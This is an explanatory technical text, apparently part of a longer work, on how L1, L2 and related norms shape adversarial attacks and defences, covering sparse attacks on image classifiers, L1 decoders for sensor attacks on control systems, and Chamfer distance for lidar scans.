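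The choice of units also affects which coordinate an L1 attack changes. If the first coordinate in the example is a length in metres and an engineer switches to millimetres, its gradient entry falls from 0.6 to 0.0006. The L1 attack then changes the second coordinate instead, although the device and the classifier's decisions are the same as before.

### Sensors with a limited range

If no coordinate in the example can change by more than 0.5, the L1 attacker can no longer put the whole budget on the first coordinate. The best perturbation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which lowers the gain from 0.6 to 0.45 and raises the effective support from 1 to 2.

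A real sensor's range imposes this kind of cap. An accelerometer with a range of ±19.6 metres per second squared reads 9.8 on its vertical axis when it lies flat. An attacker can raise that reading by at most 9.8 and lower it by at most 29.4, so the cap depends on the current reading and the direction of the change.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derived the general rule for images with values between 0 and 1. The attacker ranks the coordinates by the size of their gradient entries and pushes each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. If the values are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each coordinate is 0.5 from that end on average, so a budget of ε should change about 2ε coordinates. Croce and Hein prove that the expected number is at least roughly 1.5ε and report that it is actually above 2ε. With their L1 budget of 12, about 25 of an image's 3,072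 numbers change, or less than 1%.

At that budget the linear approximation is doubtful, because the step drives about 25 values to 0 or 1. Attack programs therefore take many steps and recompute the gradient each time. Changing so few coordinates per step would be slow, so Croce and Hein's program starts by altering a fifth of all coordinates per step, then adjusts this number to match the best perturbation found so far. Towards the end, the steps altered on the order of 2ε coordinates, although the program did not require this.

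After each step, earlier programs shrank the perturbation to fit the L1 budget and then clipped any values that fell outside the range, which can leave part of the budget unused. In the four-coordinate example, clipping (1, 0, 0, 0) at 0.5 gives a gain of only 0.3, compared with 0.45 for the best capped perturbation. Croce and Hein enforce both limits together and conclude that previous work had overestimated how well models resist L1 attacks. A cap much tighter than the sensor's range could weaken an attack further, and Shirian and colleagues tested this on images.

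### The mean and the median

A defender has the opposite problem of working out the true value from readings that an attacker may have altered. Suppose five thermometers measure the same room at 20 degrees, and an attacker makes one read 40. The defender receives 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40 and looks for the single temperature that fits them best.

Least squares minimises the L2 norm of the residuals, the differences between the readings and the estimate, which gives the mean, 24 degrees. Least absolute deviation minimises the L1 norm of the residuals, which gives the median, 20 degrees.

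| Estimate | Residuals | L2 norm | L1 norm | L0 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (mean) | −4, −4, −4, −4, 16 | 17.9 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 (median) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The least-squares estimate spreads the disagreement over all five thermometers, because four errors of 4 and one of 16 have a smaller L2 norm than a single error of 20. The L1 estimate assigns all of it to one thermometer, which is correct in this case.

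The L1 estimate also stays correct however large the false reading is. Raising the estimate from 20 by a small amount h adds 4h to the total distance from the four unaltered readings and subtracts only h from the distance to the altered one, so the L1 norm rises by 3h whether the altered thermometer reads 40 or 400. The mean would be 24 with a reading of 40 and 96 with a reading of 400.

The median fails once the attacker controls a majority of the sensors. If the attacker sets three of five thermometers to 40, the median is 40, and the two unaltered ones appear to be faulty.

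The median resists sparse changes, but if no one attacks and the noise is Gaussian, the median of many readings has a variance about 57% higher than the mean's. Noise also lets an attacker shift the median slightly. If the honest readings are 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 and the attacker changes the lowest to 40, the median rises from 20.0 to 20.1.

### L1 as a substitute for counting

A defender who believes that the attacker reached only a few sensors would like to minimise the L0 count, which means finding the explanation with the fewest altered sensors. This is easy for five thermometers. In general, it means trying sets of sensors one after another, and there are about 834 million ways to choose 12 sensors out of 35. In their survey *Sparsity in control problems*, Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on every large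 case.

Engineers minimise the L1 norm instead of the L0 count because the L1 norm is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two perturbations is never higher than the average of its values at the two. A program minimising a convex function can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The L0 count is not convex, because the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a count of 1 but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a count of 2.

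Ballotta and colleagues describe L1 as the best convex approximation of L0. More exactly, if no coordinate can change by more than 1, L1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds the L0 count. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) argues that resisting an L1 budget is harder than resisting an L0 budget of the same size, because every perturbation within the L0 budget is also within the L1 budget. This holds for pixel values between 0 and 1, which cannot change by more than 1, but not for thermometer readings in degrees, where changing one reading by 20 gives an L0 count of 1 and an L1 norm of 20.

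Defenders use the substitution in two standard forms. Basis pursuit finds a true state and an attack that together reproduce the readings exactly, with the L1 norm of the attack as small as possible. For the five thermometers, this gives the median. Lasso allows for noise by minimising the sum of the squared leftover errors plus λ times the L1 norm of the attack, where the engineer chooses λ.

With λ = 2, Lasso estimates the room temperature as 20.25 degrees and the attack as 18.75. The L1 term shrinks the estimated attack, leaving an error of 1 degree on the altered thermometer, which raises the temperature estimate by 0.25 degrees. This bias would be the same if the thermometer read 400. A smaller λ reduces the bias, but Lasso then classifies more of the ordinary noise as attacks.

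### Recovering the state of a system under attack

Most control systems have to estimate many changing quantities, and few of their sensors measure the same thing. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extended the L1 approach to this case. The idea of replacing L0 with L1 came from Candès and Tao's work on error correction.

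Their model has a state s, a list of quantities that determines how the system develops, such as the speeds and angles of the generators in a power grid. At each time step t,

s(t + 1) = A s(t)

x′(t) = C s(t) + δ(t)

The matrix A turns the state at one step into the state at the next, and the matrix C turns the state into the readings the sensors would give without an attack. The defender knows both matrices and receives x′, the altered readings. The perturbation δ(t) is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control and can be any number for the others. Because the defender knows A, recovering the initial state is enough to recover all later states.

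The model limits the number of sensors attacked but not the size of the attack. *LQR Control with Sparse Adversarial Disturbances* (Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2022) states that attackers often disturb only a few channels, at a few moments, to avoid detection and save computing resources. The paper gives this as a reason to study sparse attacks but does not test it. Assuming that only a few sensors are attacked is easiest to justify when an attacker has to take over devices one by one, as in attacks through a few wearable sensors.

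Fawzi and colleagues prove exactly how many attacked sensors a decoder (a program that recovers the state from the readings) can tolerate. It can correct any attack on q sensors if and only if, for every pair of different initial states, the unattacked readings of more than 2q sensors would differ at some point in the first T steps.

Suppose two states give different readings on only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, the attacker can make q of these sensors report what they would in the second state. If the second state is true, the attacker can make the other q report what they would in the first. The defender receives the same readings in both cases, so cannot tell which state is true.

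Five thermometers in one room satisfy the condition for q = 2, since two different temperatures give different readings on all five. Four thermometers satisfy it only for q = 1, because if two read 20 and two read 40, either pair could be the altered one.

In this four-thermometer case, the defender can at least narrow the answer to two temperatures. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) generalizes this result. If the defender could still determine the state after removing any 2q sensors, an attack on q sensors leaves only the true state as an explanation. If the defender could always determine it after removing q sensors, but not always after removing 2q, a finite set of possible states remains. With less redundancy than that, the set can be infinite.

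The defender can also gain redundancy by waiting. Fawzi and colleagues give an example that we can picture as five tanks in a ring, each with its own gauge. At every step, the contents of each tank move to the next one. At a single instant, only one gauge measures each quantity, so the defender can't correct even one false reading. After five steps, every gauge has measured all five quantities, and the defender can correct attacks on any two gauges.

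No decoder can correct attacks on half or more of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all choices of A and C, a decoder can correct attacks on any number below half if it waits for as many steps as the state has variables. "Almost all" is meant in the technical sense, and an engineered system can easily be an exception. Their power-grid example is one, because the defender can't determine the state without the grid's single angle sensor. By their condition, the defender is therefore not guaranteed to correct an attack on even one sensor.

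### Grouping each sensor's errors over time

Fawzi and colleagues count attacked sensors over several time steps by arranging the errors in a table with one row per sensor and one column per step. The ideal decoder finds the state that leaves the fewest non-zero rows, which is the L0 problem again. Their practical decoder computes a norm of each row, such as L2 or L-infinity, and minimises the sum. They call this sum an L1/Lr norm, where r stands for the norm used within a row.

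The grouping matters when a sensor is wrong repeatedly. Suppose four sensors each take four readings, and four of the sixteen readings are wrong by 1.

| Errors | Plain L1 | L1/L2 | L1/L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor wrong at all four steps | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A different sensor wrong at each step | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two patterns have the same plain L1 norm. The grouped norms are smaller when one sensor has all the errors, so minimising them favours explanations with few faulty sensors, each of which may be wrong at every step.

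Grouping also solves the earlier problem with the accelerometer chip, where the L1 norm of the sideways disturbance rose from 0.98 to 1.39 when the manufacturer mounted the chip at 45 degrees. If we take the L2 norm over the three axes at each time step and then add up these norms, the disturbance measures 0.98 in either position.

The L1/Lr decoder needs a stricter condition than the ideal decoder does. It corrects all attacks on q sensors if and only if, for any two different states, no q rows of the difference between their readings account for half or more of the sum of the row norms. The difference must therefore appear on many sensors and be spread fairly evenly among them.

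The choice of units can also change the L1 decoder's answer. Suppose one of the five thermometers reports in tenths of a degree, so that the correct readings are 200, 20, 20, 20 and 20, and the attacker changes the 200 to 400. An estimate of 20 degrees leaves an L1 error of 200, while an estimate of 40 leaves an error of only 80 (20 on each unaltered thermometer). The L1 decoder therefore returns 40. The ideal decoder still returns 20, because that estimate requires only one false reading instead of four. If all the readings are converted to degrees, the L1 decoder also returns 20.

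Fawzi and colleagues tested the decoder in two simulations. The first used a random system with 25 state variables and 20 sensors, and the false readings were 20 times larger than the state. When fewer than 6 sensors were attacked, the L1/L2 decoder recovered the state in all 200 trials within 15 time steps. The theoretical maximum is 9 attacked sensors out of 20.

The second simulation used a standard model of a power grid with 14 buses (connection points), 5 generators and 35 sensors. The L1/L-infinity decoder recovered the state in all 200 trials with up to 4 attacked sensors, and in more than 90% of trials with up to 12. The simulation excluded attacks on the angle sensor, for the reason given above.

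In both simulations, the attacked sensors were chosen at random and the model had no measurement noise. The results are good evidence that L1 decoders cope with arbitrary faults, but weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the grid and chooses the sensors where the decoder's condition fails.

### Attackers who switch between sensors

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the same sensors, because gaining control of a sensor usually takes far longer than estimating the state. Ballotta and colleagues also consider this the more realistic model. Chang, Hu and Tomlin (2015), in *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, object that an attacker who gets into a shared network may be able to reach every device on it. They cite a security study of traffic lights in which access at one point was enough to send commands to any intersection.

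An attacker who moves to a different sensor at each step soon puts an error in every row of the error table, so a decoder that looks for few non-zero rows no longer works. Chang and colleagues stack all the errors into one long vector and minimise its plain L1 norm. The vector stays sparse as long as the attacker alters few readings in total, whichever sensors they come from.

The counting condition then requires that, for any two different states, more than 2qT individual readings differ over T steps, where q is the number of sensors attacked per step. Chang and colleagues prove that, for suitably designed systems, the largest tolerable q is the same as for a fixed set of sensors, but the decoder may need more steps. With 8 state variables and 10 sensors, their theorem requires about 35 steps instead of 8.

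They present this as a guarantee for their L1 decoder, but the condition only counts the readings that differ, which is enough for an L0 decoder. An L1 decoder also needs the differences to be spread evenly, as the thermometer in tenths of a degree shows. The simulations are consistent with this gap. For every number of attacks below the theoretical limit, the decoder succeeded in more than 80% of trials with 10 sensors and only 8 steps, and in more than 90% with 12 sensors. The shorter wait could also explain some of the failures.

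Chang and colleagues then simulated a quadrotor drone that sends five measurements to a control centre. The attacker adds a steadily growing error to one position reading and random noise to one other reading, and the choice of that other reading can change at each step. The researchers compared the L1 decoder with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a system model with noisy readings. Like the mean, a Kalman filter is a least-squares method, and the growing error pulled its estimate far from the true path. The L1 decoder was right most of the time but made occasional large errors. When the researchers used the decoder to estimate and remove the attack before running the Kalman filter, the filter's estimate followed the true path.

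In another simulation, the attacker falsified up to two GPS position readings at a time and the drone steered by its own estimates. With only three measurements, the decoder can correct one attack per step, and the combined method left a small position error. With five or eight, the combined method kept the drone on its planned path. Extra measurements did not help the Kalman filter on its own.

The result also depended on the drone's controller. With a standard controller, the counting condition did not guarantee any corrections, because some patterns of motion appeared in only one of the five measurements. A small adjustment to the controller made every pattern appear in all five.

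### Small L1 norms and few sensors

Among the explanations that fit a set of readings, the one with the smallest L1 norm tends to involve few sensors, but the norm is not a count of the sensors an attacker changed. Changing each of 100 meters by 0.01 gives an L1 norm of 1, while changing a single meter by 20 gives 20.

Minimising L1 can also completely miss an attack on many sensors. If an attacker raises all five thermometers by 5 degrees, the readings still agree, so the temperature estimate is 25 degrees with no residual. The perturbation has an L1 norm of 25, but the decoder estimates its size as zero. As Ballotta and colleagues explain, an attacker who knows the matrix C can hide an attack completely by making the readings match another possible state. This may be impossible for an attacker who controls only a few sensors.

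## Attack experiments on camera images and lidar

For a linear model, the best attack under an L1 budget changes one coordinate, or a few if each coordinate has a limited range. Image classifiers are not linear, so it takes experiments to find out how sparse L1 attacks on them are, and whether the attacks stop working when they can't be sparse. Two studies from 2026 examined these questions. Duhme and colleagues varied the norm that limits the attack, and Shirian and colleagues kept an L1 budget but also limited the change to each pixel value.

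### Earlier L1 attacks

Some early sparse attacks on images did not use L1 at all. One picked out the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's answer, and another changed a single pixel. The elastic-net attack, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, added an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. It searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · g(x′)

where g(x′) is the margin by which the classifier still prefers the correct class, or zero once it no longer does. The constants β and c set how much weight the L1 norm and the margin receive.

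Later programs limited the L1 norm of the perturbation. SLIDE, by Tramèr and Boneh (2019), changes only the coordinates whose gradient entries are in the top 1% at each step. APGD-L1, by Croce and Hein, keeps pixel values within their valid range while it runs. FMN-L1, by Pintor and colleagues (2021), adjusts the limit as it runs to find the perturbation with the smallest L1 norm that fools the classifier. Duhme and colleagues point out that Croce and Hein designed APGD-L1 to produce sparse perturbations but did not check their sparsity with an independent measure.

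### Norms between L1 and L2

L1 and L2 belong to a family of norms with a parameter p:

‖δ‖ₚ = (abs(δ₁)^p + … + abs(δₙ)^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives L1, and 2 gives L2. Duhme and colleagues tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They used the program APGD-L1 for p = 1 and a different one, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, from p = 1.01 upward.

At each step, Auto-Frank-Wolfe finds the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the model. If no pixel reaches the end of its range, the size of each change is proportional to abs(gᵢ)^(1/(p−1)), where g is the gradient. The exponent grows quickly as p approaches 1, which magnifies the differences between gradient entries. For the gradient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the changes relative to the largest are:

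| p | Exponent | Relative changes | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.17, 0 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.03, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 1, 0.10, 0.003, 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1, 0.001, almost 0, 0 | 1.0 |

For a linear model, then, the perturbation becomes steadily sparser as p falls towards 1.

Duhme and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers. Five were convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the image, and four were transformers, which compare patches from all over the image. The images came from two datasets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), one of flowers and one of German traffic signs.

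*Measuring Adversarial Changes to Sensor Readings with L2, L1 and Cosine Similarity* uses a separate attack budget for each combination of model, dataset and p, because the same budget allows different perturbations under different norms. Each budget is set so that the attack cuts accuracy to a third of its original value. For example, a model that classified 90% of clean images correctly would get 30% right under every attack. Any difference in shape between the perturbations is therefore not a side effect of some attacks being more damaging.

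They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. For the Gini index, we sort the n magnitudes from smallest to largest and divide each by the L1 norm to give shares p₁ to pₙ. The index is then

1 − 2 · (sum of pₖ · (n − k + ½) / n)

The four thermometers with δ = (1, −2, 0, 2) have shares, in ascending order, of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the index is 0.35. The index would be 0 if all four readings changed equally and 0.75 if only one changed.

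Neither measure depends on where in the picture the changes are, so Duhme and colleagues also introduced three measures of smoothness. The first two blur the perturbation or remove its fine detail, then record how much it changes. They repeat this at ten strengths and give the weaker ones more weight. The third predicts the perturbation at each pixel from its values and slopes at neighbouring pixels, then takes the L2 norm of the errors. An isolated spike produces larger errors than a steady ramp.

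Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but both sparsity measures had a peak near 1.3. For adversarially trained models (those whose training included attacked images), this peak was the highest point of the curve.

To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose lowest score was highest. The chosen values clustered tightly around 1.3 for convolutional networks but varied more for transformers, often falling between 1.4 and 1.5. The researchers recommend values from 1.3 to 1.5 and call the usual choices of 1 and 2 suboptimal in most cases.

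The second half of that conclusion follows partly from the method. If smoothness is lowest at p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, rescaling gives each end a score of 0 on one of the measures, so neither end can score best overall. The experiment provides evidence about where between the ends the compromise lies, but the smoothness measures it relies on don't divide by the size of the perturbation. Doubling every change therefore makes a perturbation twice as rough by all three measures. Attacks with p near 2 probably need a smaller L2 norm to do the same damage, which would make them look smoother even if their shape were no different.

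The peak in sparsity near p = 1.3 is also hard to interpret. Duhme and colleagues attribute it mainly to the switch between attack programs, but they describe APGD-L1 as less sparse than Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 in one passage and as more sparse in another. By the L0 count, APGD-L1 changed more pixels on most models. The sparsity of an "L1 attack" evidently depends on the program as well as the norm, so the peak is weak evidence that L1 itself gives less sparse attacks than p = 1.3.

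### Limiting the largest change

Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks need large changes to a few pixel values. They ran APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1 with an L1 budget of 4 on the small CIFAR images and 20 on the larger ImageNet photographs. They then repeated each attack with the same budget but capped the change to any single value, at levels from 64/255 of the pixel range down to 2/255.

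A budget of 4 would let an attacker change four values of a CIFAR image from zero to full brightness. If the change to each value is capped at 16/255, using the whole budget requires changing at least 64 of the image's 3,072 values.

The attack program has to apply the cap while it searches. Suppose a step proposes the perturbation (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the L1 budget is 0.5 and the cap on each coordinate is 0.3. The program subtracts the same amount from every magnitude, sets negative results to zero and lowers anything still above the cap to the cap. It adjusts the amount until the total fits the budget. Here it subtracts 0.1 and gets (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0). Without a cap, it would subtract 0.2 and get (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0). Clipping that result afterwards would give (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) and leave a fifth of the budget unused.

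For each combination of model and attack, Shirian and colleagues report the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate. Five of the 18 results were:

| Images and model | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in median peak | Rise in median effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
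| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FMN-L1 | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% | 90% | 780% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 649% |

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for example, APGD-L1 fooled the classifier on 89.0% of the images it had classified correctly. When no value could change by more than 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 85.0%. This limit reduced the median peak by 97% and increased the effective support more than eightfold.

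The chosen cap was at most 32/255 in all 18 combinations. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. The 97% is unsurprising because Shirian and colleagues set a threshold for each cap of keeping at least 95% of the attack's success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. The median cap was 8/255 at thresholds of both 90% and 95%, but rose to 32/255 at 99%.

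Capped attacks might have looked less concentrated only because they used less of the budget. Shirian and colleagues' reruns without the cap, at the same L1 norm, rule this out. For the images on which the capped attack succeeded, the medians for APGD-L1 were:

| Images | Perturbation | Peak change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Capped | 0.063 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncapped, same L1 | 0.306 | 37 |
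| ImageNet | Capped | 0.016 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet | Uncapped, same L1 | 0.457 | 215 |

The uncapped attacks still succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97% of the ImageNet ones, so both shapes worked. The two perturbations have the same L1 norm. Since the L1 norm is the L2 norm times the square root of the effective support, these medians imply that the capped perturbation's L2 norm was roughly a third smaller on CIFAR-10 and two thirds smaller on ImageNet.

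Clipping an attack to the cap after the search worked much less well than applying the cap during the search. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, both APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 succeeded about 92% of the time when they applied the cap during the search. Clipping afterwards reduced this to 47% for APGD-L1 and 4% for FMN-L1. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which is probably why its attacks usually fail when part of the perturbation is removed. If L1 attacks fail after an engineer clips them to a sensor's range, this is therefore only weak evidence that the system is robust.

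In the last row of the first table, the attack succeeded more often with a cap than without one, and its success was even higher at 32/255 (78.75%). Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so an ideal uncapped attack could never do worse, and this one must have missed perturbations that would have worked. In a separate test on 700 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the capped attack led by 4 percentage points after one run and by 2 points after five. Keeping 95% of a weak attack's success is easier than keeping 95% of the best possible success. This matters less on CIFAR-10, where APGD-L1 came within 2.3 points of a stronger combination of attacks.

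These results contradict the claim that L1 attacks must put large changes in a few places, but they don't show that L1 attacks usually spread over the whole image. The capped ImageNet perturbations had a median effective support of 1,770 out of about 150,000 values, or just over 1%. On CIFAR-10, the largest 5% of the changes made up 98.65% of the median capped perturbation's L1 norm. In most of these settings, an attacker could avoid large changes to individual values and still leave most of the image almost unchanged. The clearest exception is CIFAR-100 with a cap of 2/255, where using the full budget means changing at least 510 of the 3,072 values.

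### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training changed the attacks in both studies, but in different ways. Duhme and colleagues trained their models on batches that were 75% attacked images, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. This made sparse attacks much less effective, and attacks with p near 1 then had to change almost the whole image to reach the target accuracy. The best compromise for p also varied more and was generally higher, rising from 1.3 to 1.7 for the transformer Swin-T v2.

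Shirian and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained against attacks in different norms. On a model trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 could still be capped at 32/255. On one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, the cap could go no lower than 64/255, and the effective support barely changed. On two models trained against L-infinity attacks, every cap they tried reduced APGD-L1's success by more than 5%.

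A plausible explanation is that training against a norm removes the attacks typical of that norm. L-infinity training teaches a model to withstand small changes to every pixel, so an L1 attacker has to make larger changes in fewer places. Training with p between 1 and 2 also covers concentrated attacks, which pushes the attacker to spread the changes over more pixels. Neither study tested this.

The figures for robust models are also less certain, because the attacks rarely succeeded. SLIDE succeeded on 6% of images against the ImageNet model, or about 44 images, so each one accounts for more than 2% of the result. Against the L1-trained model, both attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time.

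### Norms as predictors of detection

A detector can also perform differently on attacks with equal norms. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2023) tested two detectors, MagNet and Squeezer, on 18,062 altered versions of CIFAR-10 images, made with ten attacks in 222 configurations. All of the altered images fooled the classifier. MagNet reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean images and flags it if the reconstruction differs too much. Squeezer compares the classifier's outputs for the image and for a simplified copy.

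In the experiments, some pairs of altered images had nearly identical norms but opposite results. The table adds the effective support, calculated from the reported L1 and L2 figures.

| Attack | L2 | L1 | L-infinity | Effective support | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 10.72 | 477.5 | 0.682 | 1,985 | Neither |
| Basic iterative method | 10.73 | 478.1 | 0.673 | 1,986 | Both |
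| Elastic net | 33.87 | 1,795.8 | 0.864 | 2,811 | Neither |
| Carlini and Wagner L2 | 33.87 | 1,793.8 | 0.867 | 2,805 | Both |

All four attacks changed all 3,072 values, so the L0 count doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the effective support. The elastic-net example is far from sparse, despite the L1 term in the attack.

These examples are extreme. An L2 norm of 33.87 means a root mean square change of 0.61, where 1 is the range from black to full brightness, so the last two images can hardly have resembled the originals. Puccetti and colleagues don't state whether the images in each pair came from the same photograph. The pairs prove that changes with equal norms can differ in detectability, but they don't show how often this happens.

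Puccetti and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict each detector's output from the measured size of the perturbation.

| Measures available | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Squeezer |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| L-infinity | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| L2 | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| L1 | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| All four | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Eight image-quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |

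L1 and L2 were about equally useful alone, and combining the norms helped considerably. The eight image-quality measures did slightly better than the combined norms. One of them is the angle between the clean and altered images, which carries the same information as cosine similarity. It was among the four most useful quality measures for Squeezer but not for MagNet. Another, the mean squared error, is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so it adds nothing to L2 when all images are the same size.

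The predictions were much less reliable for unfamiliar attacks. When Puccetti and colleagues left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy ranged from 100% for the basic iterative method to 40% (MagNet) and 32% (Squeezer) for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. All the altered images came from at most 100 photographs. If versions of the same photograph appeared in both the training and test data, the accuracies in the table are probably too high.

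The same researchers hoped that testers could use perturbation measurements to group similar attacks and try only one from each group. Their follow-up, *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, used 12 attacks, two classifiers and 22,200 altered images per classifier. The norms and quality measures grouped a few attacks with very similar formulas, but did not match other closely related attacks and left many ungrouped. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving out attacks because their perturbations have similar measurements makes a test less valid. Reporting several norms describes a set of attacks better than reporting one, but it can't replace running each attack.

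### Chamfer distance for lidar scans

When an attacker deletes or inserts lidar points, the entries of the old and new vectors no longer line up, and padding the shorter vector doesn't fix this. Suppose a scan contains three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 10 metres, and an attacker deletes the first. Padding the remaining list with a zero gives (2, 10, 0), which differs from (1, 2, 10) by (1, 8, −10). The L1 norm of this difference is 19, even though neither remaining point moved, because the subtraction pairs each one with the wrong original.

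Chamfer distance avoids this by matching nearest points. Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, define it for an original scan P and an altered scan Q as

(sum over x in P of the squared distance to the nearest y in Q) + (sum over y in Q of the squared distance to the nearest x in P)

In the example, the deleted point at 1 metre is 1 metre from its nearest surviving neighbour, and every other point has an exact match. The Chamfer distance is therefore 1 square metre. In their experiments, Mahima and colleagues replaced each sum with a mean, which makes scans with different numbers of points easier to compare. The mean would give 1/3 of a square metre here.

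Chamfer distance also has weaknesses. If the attacker deletes the point at 10 metres instead, the nearest remaining point is 8 metres away and the distance is 64 square metres, so removing an isolated point counts far more than removing one from a dense surface. Inserting an exact copy of a point adds nothing to the distance. Moving points can also add little if they land near the old positions of others. If ten points stand in a row 1 metre apart and the attacker moves them all 1 metre along the row, nine land where another point used to be. The Chamfer distance with means is only 0.2 square metres, while the L1 norm of the shift is 10 metres.

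Mahima and colleagues studied attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every lidar point as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They attacked six networks on 500 scans from SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled driving scans. One attack shifted existing points, another copied influential points and shifted the copies, and a third deleted influential points. The table gives the segmentation score after each attack as a fraction of the score on clean scans. These results are for the largest shift they tested (0.09 on their scale) and for inserting or deleting 9% of the points.

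| Network | Shifted | Inserted | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| PointNet++ | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| MinkUnet | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| PolarNet | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| SPVCNN | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

These scores alone don't show which attack is most efficient, because the attacks changed the scans by different amounts. Mahima and colleagues took Chamfer distance into account and judged shifting to be the most effective attack on every network except PointNet, where insertion did more damage relative to the size of the change. The code for PointNet rescales the coordinates first, which reduces the effect of a shift.

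In scoring the deletion attacks, Mahima and colleagues counted every deleted point as a mistake, reasoning that the vehicle can't detect a car whose points have vanished. When they scored only the surviving points, four of the six networks did about as well as on clean scans, so the missing points accounted for almost all of the drop in those networks' scores.

They also compared two ways of limiting the shifting attack. One used only an L2 limit, while the other capped each coordinate's change (an L-infinity limit) and penalised the squared L2 distance during the search. They measured each method by dividing the Chamfer distance by the percentage points of segmentation score lost. The second method needed less change per point lost on all six networks, from about 7% less on Cylinder3D to 60% less on PointNet++. Because the methods differed in both the norm and the search, the comparison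 can't separate their effects.

### Centimetre shifts and missed pedestrians

Dividing space into a grid of small boxes, called voxels, makes it possible to use L2 again, because each set of numbers belongs to a fixed box. Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025), in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, attacked object detectors after this step, using a small neural network that adds a perturbation to each occupied voxel's position and brightness values. They trained the network to cause detection errors while penalising the average L2 norm per voxel and the average shift across all voxels. The second penalty was meant to keep the network from sliding the whole scene in one direction.

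They tested one detector on each of two collections of driving scans, SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on NuScenes.

| | KITTI, SECOND | NuScenes, CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L2 change | 0.088% | 0.045% |
| Equivalent at 10 to 30 metres | 0.9 to 2.6 cm | 0.5 to 1.4 cm |
| Largest L2 change | 0.604% | 0.092% |
| Average precision, clean | 67.7% | 55.4% |
| Average precision, attacked | 62.1% | 42.2% |
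| Relative loss | 8.3% | 23.9% |

Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. Abraha and colleagues describe the NuScenes figure as weighted by class frequency, but it matches the unweighted average of their ten class scores.

The losses varied widely by object type. On KITTI, average precision fell by about 13% for pedestrians and 14% for cyclists but only 0.2% for cars. On NuScenes, it fell by 68% for barriers, 32% for pedestrians and 5% for buses. A single L2 figure for a whole scan is therefore a poor predictor of which objects the detector will miss. Abraha and colleagues suggest that precision falls more for small objects because fewer lidar points land on them.

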